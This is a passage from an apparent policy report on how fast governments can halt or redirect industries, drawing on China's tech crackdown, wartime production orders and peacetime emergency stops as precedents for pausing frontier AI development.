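China could also draft laws faster when its leaders made them a priority. Its cybersecurity law took about a year to draft because leaders considered it important for national security and asked for a short process. The law on online retail took five years, during which the drafters held more than a hundred public conferences and technology companies had many chances to influence the text.

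In an AI emergency, a delay of a few weeks could do more harm than the five-year delay did in online retail. Zhang finds the same pattern in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, where officials ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the central government imposed drastic restrictions. Wuhan is a closer parallel to an AI emergency than the platform campaign is, because the danger grew while the warnings were not getting through. A Chinese AI laboratory might face similar pressures if its staff discovered something alarming about a model that local officials were proud of.

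### What the campaign cost and how it ended

Creemers estimates that the campaign reduced the market value of Chinese platform companies by around $1.5 trillion. Other estimates range from just over $1 trillion to the "trillions" in Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*. Didi alone lost $38 billion in a month. It is hard to know how much of the total loss regulators caused, because China's Covid restrictions and worsening relations with the United States also depressed the economy. Share prices can also fall without a matching loss of useful work.

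The effect on jobs is clearer. New hiring at the top ride-hailing, retail, gaming and social media companies was down 50 per cent in December 2021 from a year earlier, according to figures from the networking site Maimai cited by a Rhodium Group analyst in DigiChina. Technology companies elsewhere were hiring heavily at the time. Layoffs continued into late 2022, although by then companies in other countries were also cutting staff. The Japanese investor SoftBank said it would hold off investing in China until the extent of the crackdown became clear.

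Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, even though the campaign was at its most intense that year. Regulators had hardly touched robotics, semiconductors, biotechnology or business software, so investors could put their money there. Consumer platforms bore most of the losses, which the government seems to have been willing to accept until the wider economy weakened.

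Officials began to soften their tone in 2022. In May Vice-Premier Liu He spoke in support of the platform economy, and in December the leadership promised to help the sector grow and hire. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, a senior financial regulator, said the correction of 14 platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete", and Didi began accepting new users again. Many saw Ant's fine of nearly $1 billion in July 2023, 32 months after its failed share sale, as the end of the campaign, though most of the new rules stayed in force.

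Ant's case also shows that when officials stop something before deciding how it may resume, the terms can take months to settle. Regulators gave the company a list of required improvements on 26 December 2020, 53 days after the suspension, and more detailed demands the following April. Ant had to become a financial holding company, and it sold half of its lending business to state companies. Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from over 50 per cent to about 6. Didi had to wait almost six months after its fine before it could accept new users, and the CAC never fully explained its findings.

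China's leaders probably ended the campaign more because the economy was weak than because the companies had passed any test. If an AI pause depended on their attention, they might likewise lift it when growth slowed or a foreign rival moved ahead, even though the danger remained.

### What the campaign left running

None of these actions stopped research. Officials worked mainly through stock exchanges, app stores and licensing bodies, which stand between a company and its investors or customers. A developer can train an AI model without going through any of them. Barring Didi from signing up new users was a limited access halt, and the gaming rules were an access halt for one age group. None of the actions was a training halt. Only the separate 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining targeted computing itself.

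Officials did redirect companies to some extent. They made clear that they wanted companies to work on semiconductors and other basic technologies instead of shopping and games, and big platforms such as Alibaba and Baidu increased their investment in chip design and AI, according to a DigiChina contributor. This took years and relied on companies working out what Beijing wanted. It also pushed money and engineers into the industry that an AI pause would have to stop.

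AI now has much of the official support that platforms enjoyed before 2020. Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that China's recent AI legislation does little to protect the public. Instead, it helps the industry by signalling government support and coordinating officials and companies. If her earlier model applies to AI, regulators will hesitate to restrain developers until a crisis reaches China's top leaders, and then act abruptly.

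China may not treat AI companies exactly as it treated technology companies in 2020–2022. Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers had shaped China's AI rules through long debate, so the people who write these rules know the technology better than the leaders who halted Ant's listing knew finance. Xi has also taken an interest in AI's dangers before any disaster. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

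### Registration, security assessments and research

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably reliable. A non-binding national standard issued in 2025 adds 31 categories of risk to check, most of which concern content, discrimination and commercial conduct.

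The CAC could stop new services from launching by withholding registration from models, much as the publishing regulator used game licences, and nobody would have to declare an emergency. Withdrawing a model that people already use would require an order, but Didi's experience suggests that the CAC could remove an app from stores within days. Companies may also act before they are ordered to. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that in 2026 some large platforms suspended AI agents that played human-like characters while they reviewed new compliance requirements.

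Registration under the 2023 rules applies only to services offered "to the public". The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that this exempts research and tools that organisations build for their own use. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally to speed up its own research without registering it.

Other measures apply more directly to research but are weak tools for an emergency. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules on the ethical review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a system that relies mainly on institutions reviewing themselves, which is of limited use if the institution itself wants to move quickly. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk prevention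 and supervision but sets no detailed obligations. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

China therefore appears to have no AI-specific procedure for stopping a training run. The lack of one may matter less than it would in the United States, because Chinese officials stopped Ant's listing with a draft rule and a summons, and few Chinese companies challenge the government in court. A phone call from a senior official might be enough. But the official would need to know which laboratory to call, and engineers would need to know whether the order covered one training run, all training, or internal use as well.

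### Emergency plans for AI

China's government has done more to prepare for an AI emergency than it had for a crisis in the platform economy. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide the response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery.

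The guidelines are advice to AI service providers, and they cover attacks such as tampering with a model as well as AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped because existing measures mainly address harmful content and security. They recommend that regulators require developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which commit a company in advance to specific precautions if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability.

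The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development as well as release. If officials made such thresholds binding and required laboratories to report test results, a failed test could start the decision process. Leaders would not have to wait for a scandal to learn of the danger, although a laboratory might still be slow to report a result that would stop its own work.

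### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Public comment ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies the day the draft came out. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), applies this requirement even to exports already under way. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account affiliated with state television.

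As with Ant, officials used a draft to change companies' behaviour before the final rules existed. The decision had taken longer. The draft came about three months after Reuters reported in July that authorities were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Any earlier work inside the government would add to that time.

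The commerce ministry plans to ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with a ministry spokesperson, lists AI that generates malicious code among the technologies to be banned and AI that helps find software flaws among those to be restricted. The spokesperson said one aim was to keep AI under human control. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (learned weights) could also face restrictions, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

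The draft would be a poor substitute for the US order of June 2026, because it does not count foreigners' use of a model through websites, apps or programming interfaces as an export (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). If Beijing used it to restrict a model, the company could still serve foreign customers from computers in China. Domestic users could also keep using the model, and researchers could keep training its successor.

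The commerce ministry can also require registration in other situations by issuing a notice, much as the US Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter. But from registration alone, the ministry learns only what a company intends to export. To block a transfer, officials would need the final restrictions, some other law or the informal pressure that worked on Ant.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Registration gives officials a last chance to object before publication. But the ministry promises nearly automatic licences for open-source releases, and the draft exempts technology that is already public, so a dangerous model could be available worldwide before officials had examined it closely.

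## How quickly did wartime governments stop and convert civilian industry?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States went further than China did in 2020–2022. They stopped civilian industries and told them what to make instead. Stopping an industry took a month or two once officials had decided, but getting useful work out of it afterwards usually took longer.

| Action | From | To | Time |
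|---|---|---|---|
| British power over labour and property | German attack in the west, 10 May 1940 | Act passed, 22 May 1940 | 12 days |
| End of US civilian car production | Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Last cars, 22 February 1942 | 77 days |
| US car industry's move to war work | Last cars, 22 February 1942 | 95 per cent on defence work, July 1942 | 4 to 5 months |
| Closure of US gold mines | Order, 8 October 1942 | Final deadline, 7 December 1942 | 60 days |
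| US system for sharing out metals | Announcement, 2 November 1942 | Full operation, 1 July 1943 | 241 days |
| US ventilator orders | First contract, 30 March 2020 | Nearly all delivered, September 2020 | 5 to 6 months |

### Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of May 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Twelve days later Clement Attlee, a senior minister in Britain's new coalition government, asked the House of Commons to pass a bill giving the government control over everyone's labour and property. Attlee began speaking at 3.36 p.m., and the Commons passed the bill shortly after 5.22, according to Hansard (1940), the record of parliamentary debates. The House of Lords took it up at 5.33 and passed it the same evening. The Australian Hansard (1940) records that a month later, a minister introducing a bill copied from the Act said the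 British Parliament had passed it in less than three hours.

The Act let the government make regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the state's disposal. Attlee said the Minister of Labour could direct anyone to do any job, and would set the hours and pay the normal rate. He said officials could inspect a company's premises and books, take control of factories, and order a firm to keep running at a loss, while some firms might have to close. The government would take all the excess profits of the firms it controlled. Viscount Caldecote told the Lords that ministers could also compel unwilling managers to run their businesses as directed, and that these orders would override existing contracts (Hansard).

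Parliament could move this fast because it left the details to regulations, which either House could later annul. Officials had also kept draft defence regulations ready between the wars, and the new Act only extended an Act that Parliament had passed in August 1939.

Lack of legal power had not been the main obstacle, as Caldecote conceded that the government could already control essential industries but had not used those powers widely. Lord Strabolgi, speaking for Labour, called the bill overdue. Urgent government contracts had stalled because new firms were hiring away skilled workers at twice the usual wage, and the Ministry of Labour had apparently been unable to prevent it. Britain had been at war for more than eight months before the threat of invasion persuaded ministers to act.

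Such broad powers are easy to misuse. Sir Herbert Williams, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that the military had requisitioned 160 public transport vehicles four days earlier and handled them so badly that 100 were already under repair. If a legislature passed an equally broad AI law in an afternoon, it would be trusting officials to know which computers and engineers they needed.

### How American car production stopped

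The American car industry shows how long a government can spend on half-measures. The industry sold about 3.7 million passenger cars in 1940 and was using metal and rubber that weapons makers needed, including 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran the government's Office of Production Management (OPM) but had little power to compel anyone.

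On 17 April 1941 Knudsen asked the carmakers to cut production by a fifth from August, and they agreed. According to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*, the cut was measured from a record year of about 5.2 million cars and trucks, so the companies could still make about 4.2 million, more than in all but six previous years. A rival agency thought the cut was far too small and announced one of 50 per cent without consulting Knudsen's staff.

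The two agencies argued into the summer, then settled on compulsory cuts that would grow over the year. In August, *Time* reported a cut of 26.5 per cent for the first four months and 50 per cent for the whole year. Wanek (2026), a US Army strategist, gives 43 per cent for the year in *Arsenal in Transition*, a history of the conversion, and notes that historians disagree.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, bringing the United States into the war. On 1 January 1942 OPM froze all sales of new cars, even to customers who had already ordered one. President Roosevelt then replaced OPM with the stronger War Production Board (WPB) under Donald Nelson. On 20 January Nelson ordered carmakers to stop producing cars and light trucks on 1 February, regardless of their contracts, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *War Industries* (1942), a New Zealand newspaper report. They could finish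 their January quotas, and the last cars came off the lines on 22 February. According to the Department of War, carmakers produced 139 cars during the rest of the war.

The government took 44 days after Pearl Harbor to decide on and issue a full stop order, and companies took another 33 days to comply. But Roosevelt had begun asking industry to arm the country after Germany's attack in May 1940. Counting from then, the government took 620 days to issue the order, about 95 per cent of the total delay.

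The sales freeze resembled China's bar on new Didi users, because people who already had cars could keep driving them, subject to petrol and tyre rationing. The government also set aside 520,000 new cars for what it called essential drivers, and 30,000 were still left in April 1944, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. This stockpile made it easier to end production abruptly. Finished AI models could serve the same purpose in a training halt, since hospitals and banks could keep using them, but an access halt would leave them without that reserve.

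### Why conversion took longer

Workers began clearing the car factories at once. They broke huge machines out of their foundations with jackhammers, rebuilt the conveyors and sent half-finished parts to be melted down. In February 1942, the Office for Emergency Management's bulletin *Victory* reported that Nelson had set aside six months for converting industry as a whole. By July, Wanek reports, about 95 per cent of the car industry was doing defence work.

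But carmakers had already spent two years building up weapons production alongside their ordinary business, according to the National WWII Museum. By October 1941 they planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 per cent in converted ones. An industry with no war contracts would probably have needed far longer than five months.

Converted factories also took time to produce much. American war production grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and rapidly only towards the end of the year. According to *Industrial Mobilization*, it peaked in late 1943, nearly two years after the last civilian cars were built.

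Specialised machinery caused much of the delay. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. About 200 small firms made most of the country's machine tools, and customers waited six to twelve months for delivery. Frequent design changes also slowed production. The military made 372 changes to the first design of the B-24 bomber, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford eventually built the aircraft in batches, finishing each batch before introducing the next set of changes.

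Officials also depended on the companies to tell them what could be converted. Early estimates of the usable share of car factories ran from 15 to 50 per cent, and the industry's own estimates were near the low end. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate figures. Wanek sees no direct evidence that this was deliberate, but a Senate committee noted at the time that the companies changed their position on conversion only after the government's cuts had made car production impossible. If a government asked an AI developer how many of its engineers could switch to safety work, the developer would have the same reason to give a low number.

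The Army had 28 tanks ready for combat in 1940. Between July 1940 and July 1945, American factories built 88,410 tanks, more than half of them in plants run by car companies, and 296,429 aircraft. But Nelson thought the country had wasted its best chance to prepare, "the golden months" before the war, partly because managers feared being left with too much capacity after it. He said this to trade editors nine days before the last cars came off the line, in a talk printed in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942).

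Restarting civilian production also caused arguments. In July 1944 the WPB proposed letting companies test civilian models and buy tools for peacetime production. The armed services thought this was too early, and the agency in charge of the workforce feared that civilian jobs would keep workers away from places that needed them. Another official brokered a compromise under which the rules took effect one at a time over the summer. The WPB stopped easing its restrictions when German resistance stiffened that winter, and lifted most of them only after Japan's defeat.

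### Limitation orders, priorities, allocations and seizure

The American government used four main instruments, and each solved a different problem.

A limitation order capped or banned the manufacture of a product. The car cuts of 1941 were the first important example. By the end of 1942, about 60 such orders covered nearly 1,000 consumer products. The orders were simple to write because officials needed to know only which products they wanted to reduce. They also pushed companies towards war work, since many companies had nothing else left to make.

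A priority rating moved an order to the front of a supplier's queue but did not increase the supply of steel. As more military orders received high ratings, having one stopped guaranteeing delivery. K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, complained that the value of the company's priorities for machine tools had melted away "like snow on a hot day".

An allocation gave each user a fixed quantity instead of a place in the queue. In February 1942, for example, the WPB took control of the whole chromium supply and decided who would get it.

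In a seizure, the government took possession of a plant or mine and could run it itself. This gave officials the most control, but they then had to manage the business and usually pay for its use. A president also generally needs authority from Congress to seize a business, as the Supreme Court ruled in the steel seizure case of 1952.

The WPB's largest attempt at allocation was the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminium. Its predecessor had required manufacturers to apply to the WPB for metal every quarter, which proved too cumbersome. Under the new plan, 14 "claimant agencies", including the armed services, told the WPB how much metal they needed. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment, which the agency divided among its contractors. A company with an allotment could then be fairly sure that the metal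 existed.

Nelson announced the plan on 2 November 1942 after long conferences with the military and other agencies, according to the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) records that the plan began partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July. Full operation thus began eight months after the announcement and almost 19 months after Pearl Harbor. The government had stopped car production less than three months after the attack, but it took far longer to share out the materials this saved.

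### Order L-208 and the gold mines

Gold mining was the closest wartime equivalent of a sector halt. Officials first gave gold mines the lowest priority for machinery, and by March 1942 the mines were working with whatever equipment they already had. Copper mines were losing skilled workers to the draft and to better-paid industries. On 8 October 1942 the WPB issued Limitation Order L-208, hoping that gold miners would move to mines that produced more useful metals.

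Mine owners had to begin closing immediately. After seven days they could not break new ore or do any development work. After 60 days they had to stop everything except the maintenance that kept buildings, machinery and tunnels safe. Small mines were exempt, and an owner facing exceptional hardship could appeal by letter. Anyone who wilfully broke the order risked prison. Governments could use the same design for AI by banning new training runs at once and allowing longer to wind down work that would be dangerous or costly to cut short.

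The mines closed, but the WPB wanted the miners to move to copper and similar mines, and the U.S. Supreme Court later called the number who did "disappointingly small". Some went to other essential work. Unlike British ministers, the WPB had not ordered anyone to take a particular job. Officials twice adjusted the rules for selling the idle machinery, and kept the closure order in force until 30 June 1945, nearly 33 months after issuing it.

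No court delayed the closure, because the first owner did not sue until 1950. The owners argued that the government had taken their right to mine gold and owed them compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. A lower court agreed in six cases. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

In June 1958, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining*, the Supreme Court decided that the government owed the mine owners nothing. Justice Harold Burton reasoned that officials had temporarily regulated the use of scarce machinery and labour for the war, and that the owners' losses were incidental. He emphasised that officials had never occupied the mines, used the equipment or forced anyone to sell it.

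Justice John Harlan dissented. The mines could be used only for mining, and the government had got all it wanted by making them idle, so Harlan thought it should not matter whether officials had taken the "ceremonial step" of planting a flag there. According to the dissent, no other wartime order expressly shut down a lawful and productive industry at such severe cost. Carmakers also had to stop their main business, but they had war contracts to replace it. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented on narrower grounds and wanted the lower court to interpret a relevant statute first.

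Under Burton's reasoning, a government that made an AI developer pause training for a few months might owe it nothing, while one that took over the developer's data centre to run safety tests would probably have to pay. But the ruling relied heavily on the needs of a country at war, and a peacetime court might be more willing to award compensation. AI companies would also be unlikely to wait years before suing.

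### The ventilator orders of 2020

The Defense Production Act of 1950 preserves part of the wartime priorities system, and US agencies began using it for Covid-19 supplies in March 2020. That month General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a smaller company, Ventec Life Systems. Its workers started work at a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 31 March, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract General Motors 30000 Ventilators* (2020).

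The health department announced its contract with General Motors on 8 April, for 30,000 ventilators at a cost of $489.4 million. The company had said it would make ventilators with or without an order (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). The Act added a duty to put the government's contract ahead of other orders, and a way to require suppliers to sell General Motors parts. Philips, an established ventilator maker, received a contract worth almost $647 million for 43,000 ventilators by the end of the year (Healthcare Dive).

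In all, the department awarded ten contracts between 30 March and 28 May for about 198,000 ventilators, at nearly $2.9 billion, according to its inspector general's report *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. Officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that by September suppliers had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators ordered under priority contracts.

This was quick by wartime standards. General Motors wanted the work and had legal priority, Ventec had already designed the machine it built, the government guaranteed the sale, and nobody had to invent a new kind of factory. Even so, General Motors needed months to produce in volume, so hospitals that were short of ventilators in April could not have received many of them in time.

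### Which wartime conditions an AI crisis would share

War gave governments public consent they had lacked before. In Britain James Maxton, a left-wing MP who opposed the emergency bill in principle, declined to force a vote because so few colleagues would have joined him. American officials had no such support in 1941, when carmakers warned of mass unemployment and OPM itself feared it. If an AI laboratory warned about what its model might do, a government would probably be in the same position as in 1941, with experts alarmed and most people carrying on as usual. A visible disaster could bring consent within days, but the halt would come too late to prevent it. It helps that some AI employees and executives have already asked for a slower pace, whereas the carmakers resisted the deeper cuts.

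The wartime government was also a guaranteed customer. It paid for new plants, and on many contracts it covered a company's costs and added a fixed fee. An AI developer under a training halt would need such support less than a carmaker did, because it could keep selling access to its finished models. Under a sector halt or an access halt, it might lose most of its income, and safety work would not replace that income unless a government paid for that work.

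Both countries had planned ahead, though the American plan had a serious gap. The War Department surveyed 25,000 private factories and identified about 10,000 that could do war work. It also placed "educational orders", small contracts that let companies practise making unfamiliar weapons. Winchester estimated that one such order brought full production of a rifle forward by a year. But the department's overall plan assumed that mobilisation would start with a declaration of war. Roosevelt rejected the final version in 1939 because he was unwilling to give one agency control of the economy in peacetime. Officials had to improvise during the two years before Pearl Harbor. An AI plan that took effect only after a declared emergency would have the same gap.

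Under an educational order for AI, the government might pay a laboratory to spend a week moving staff and computers to a defensive task of the government's choosing. Both sides could then find problems with the process before a real emergency.

Wartime governments could easily check whether a car factory had stopped production, because anyone at the gate could see whether new cars were leaving. Large AI data centres are easy to find, and a handful of companies run most frontier training, so officials would know where to send an order. Compliance would be harder to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a more dangerous model or testing an old one for flaws.

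### What redirecting AI developers would require

AI would be much easier to redirect than car production in one respect. The chips that train a model can also test it, and many of the same engineers can do both jobs, so developers wouldn't have to wait a year for machine tools. A developer could probably reassign some of its computers within hours and some of its staff within days.

A government redirecting AI companies would find it harder to specify the work than wartime governments did. The Army could give Ford drawings of a bomber, even if it then changed them hundreds of times, but nobody has a design for an AI system that stays reliably under human control. Officials could more easily order bounded defensive jobs, such as repairing software flaws in hospitals and power stations, testing existing models for dangerous abilities, or building better monitoring systems, because they could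 count results such as repaired flaws and completed tests. They could also fund open-ended safety research, but they could not sensibly demand a fixed quantity of it by a set date.

An agency would also have to divide up the compute. It could copy the Controlled Materials Plan and allot each developer a quantity of computing time for approved tasks. This might take less than eight months to set up, since cloud companies already measure their customers' use. But computing time would be harder to control than steel, because a developer could use it for almost anything, while steel delivered to a tank factory generally became tanks. The agency would need engineers able to inspect what was running, and it could not rely on the companies alone to tell it which work could be converted.

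People might be the hardest part to direct. Britain could assign workers to jobs in 1940, but few democracies would do the same with AI researchers. Closing an industry does not ensure that its workers will go where they are needed, as happened with the gold miners. Researchers whose projects had stopped might join a foreign laboratory or work on open-weight models. Secure, well-paid posts in safety teams would give them a reason to stay.

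Defensive work can also make AI more dangerous, because a model trained to find and repair software flaws becomes better at finding flaws to attack. A redirection order would therefore have to specify whether developers could change a model's weights or only use existing models. Otherwise, a company could resume much of the halted training by describing it as defensive work.

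## What do emergency stops of aircraft, banks, reactors and oil rigs show?

Governments have also stopped industries in peacetime, usually after a disaster and without the public consent that war brings. In the five cases compared here, the stop came between three and a half hours and 38 days after the first alarm. Courts later ruled against two of the orders. In both cases, officials had a standing power to stop the activity but did not follow the rules for using it.

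| Stop | Trigger | Time to halt | Legal basis | Fate in court | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | Hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center, 11 September | 3½ hours | Standing control of airspace | A heliport's compensation claim failed | New security measures at airports |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Second fatal crash, 10 March | 3 days in the US | Standing power to issue emergency orders | 60 days to seek review; order stayed in force | Repair of each aircraft |
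| US banks, 1933 | Michigan closed its banks, 14 February | 20 days | Law of 1917, of doubtful use in peacetime | Congress ratified the closure after three days | Licence after official review |
| German reactors, 2011 | Fukushima accident, 11 March | 7 days | Standing power in the Atomic Energy Act | Unlawful | Three-month limit, then permanent closure by law |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explosion, 20 April | 38 days | Standing power to suspend offshore drilling | Blocked after 25 days, reissued 20 days later | Six-month limit, lifted early |

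### How the US cleared its airspace on 11 September 2001

A hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m., and a second had hit it by 9:03. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, then stopped traffic in steps. It closed New York's airports at 9:17, according to an FAA report cited by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The FAA's head, Jane Garvey, gave a spoken order barring take-offs nationwide at 9:26 and signed a written version three minutes later, AINonline (2007) reports. Shortly after a third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37, the FAA told every aircraft in flight to land at the nearest airport.

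More than 4,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered them to land, and by 12:16 p.m. no commercial or private flights remained (Dwyre 2021, *Shutting Down the Sky*). Sources put the order at 9:40 or 9:45, so controllers cleared an average of about 30 aircraft a minute for two and a half hours. The FAA had never closed the country's airspace without planning it. But controllers and pilots land aircraft every day, and most of the pilots were already in radio contact with someone who could pass on the order.

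Flights arriving from abroad were harder to deal with. Some had flown too far across the Atlantic to turn back with the fuel they had left, and about 235 landed in Canada, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*.

The FAA reopened the airspace to commercial traffic at 11 a.m. on 13 September, about 49 hours after the landing order. Airports first had to adopt new security measures, FlightGlobal reported, and Boston's airport, where two of the hijacked flights had started, stayed closed longer. Foreign airlines had to show they met the new rules before returning. Some airspace over Washington never reopened to commercial flights, and a heliport there went out of business and sued for compensation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of its claim, according to Shackelford's *U.S. Court of Appeals for Federal Circuit Affirms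 Dismissal*.

### Why the Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and Europe's regulator followed on 12 March. That day the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, Daniel Elwell, still said the agency had no basis for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Elwell issued an emergency order on 13 March, after President Trump called for one. More than 40 countries had acted before the United States, where the aircraft was built and certified.

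The evidence was still preliminary. Wreckage from Ethiopia and refined satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly, and Elwell's order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only "the possibility of a shared cause". That was enough, because US law lets the FAA's head issue an order with immediate effect after finding an aviation safety emergency. Elwell needed neither a court's permission nor a presidential declaration.

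The order also allowed aircraft in flight to continue to their "soonest planned landing" and let airlines get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask an appeals court to review the order, which meanwhile stayed in force.

The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and 135 days after its first. Regulators had some reason to wait after the first crash, because a single crash can have a cause unique to one flight, but the second crash killed 157 people while they waited.

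The fault lay in the aircraft's automated flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, on condition that airlines made specified changes to each aircraft before flying it again. The aircraft returned when Boeing and the airlines could prove they had removed the danger. Perez points out that the grounding order had set no date for the fleet's return and had not required the crash investigations to finish first.

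### How Roosevelt closed the banks before he had clear authority

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks after rescue talks for one large group failed. Depositors elsewhere feared that their states would be next and rushed to withdraw cash and gold. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials drafted a proclamation closing every bank in the country, but President Hoover, who had only days left in office, would not issue it without his successor's public support. Hoover also doubted that the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the supposed authority for the proclamation, would survive a legal challenge, according to Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism*.

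Franklin Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes how Roosevelt suspended all banking at 1 a.m. on Monday, using a text based on the drafts prepared for Hoover. Every state had already closed its banks or restricted payments by then, so the order took effect almost immediately.

Congress met on Thursday 9 March. Within nine hours it received, debated and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt signed it. The Act retroactively declared the closure legal. The government had by then kept the whole banking system shut for three days under a law that the previous president thought might not allow it.

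Roosevelt could take this risk because Congress was very likely to support him. The Senate passed the Act by 73 votes to 7, and several heads of big banks had attended the meetings where officials planned it. Most banks had already stopped normal business, so few had much to gain by suing. An AI company that was making money until the order arrived would have a stronger reason to sue before the legislature met.

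To decide which banks to reopen, officials sorted them into sound banks, weak banks that needed reorganising and insolvent banks that would stay shut. The first reopened on 13 March, and by 15 March banks with about 90 per cent of the country's banking resources were open. Around 4,000 banks never reopened.

Officials had less than a week to review thousands of banks. They published no standards in advance, and banks that were refused a licence could not appeal. Economic historians disagree about whether the review helped. William Silber instead credits a new currency that in effect guaranteed deposits, and argues that only the "financially naïve" would have trusted such a hasty inspection. Dighe replies that the public probably did not know how incomplete the bank reports were, and that even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question them.

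The bank review did not have to be accurate to be useful, because a bank becomes safer when its depositors trust it. Trust does not make a faulty aircraft or an AI model safer, so a similarly rushed review of AI could do harm by reassuring people about a model that was still dangerous.

### How Germany's reactor order lost in court

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month shutdown of eight older German reactors, at least two of which were already offline. The German states had to carry out the shutdown, and on 18 March Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to stop both reactors at its Biblis plant. RWE shut one at once, and the other was already down for scheduled work, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*.

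The ministry relied on a standing power, section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, argued that even a suspicion of danger required a thorough assessment, which nobody had made for any of the seven reactors it examined. In February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled for RWE, finding that the ministry had not given the company a proper hearing and had exceeded its discretion (Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*). Germany's top administrative court dismissed the state's appeal that December, calling the failure to consult RWE "a substantial procedural error" (World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*).

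The ruling did not restart the reactors, because a law passed in August 2011 had already closed them permanently. But that law did not make the March order lawful after the fact, as the American act of 1933 had done for the bank holiday. RWE sued for €235 million, E.ON for €380 million and EnBW for €261 million, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. EnBW lost because it had said in 2011 that it would not challenge the shutdown, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. The EnBW ruling gives German companies good reason to sue as soon as they receive an emergency order, even if they intend to obey it.

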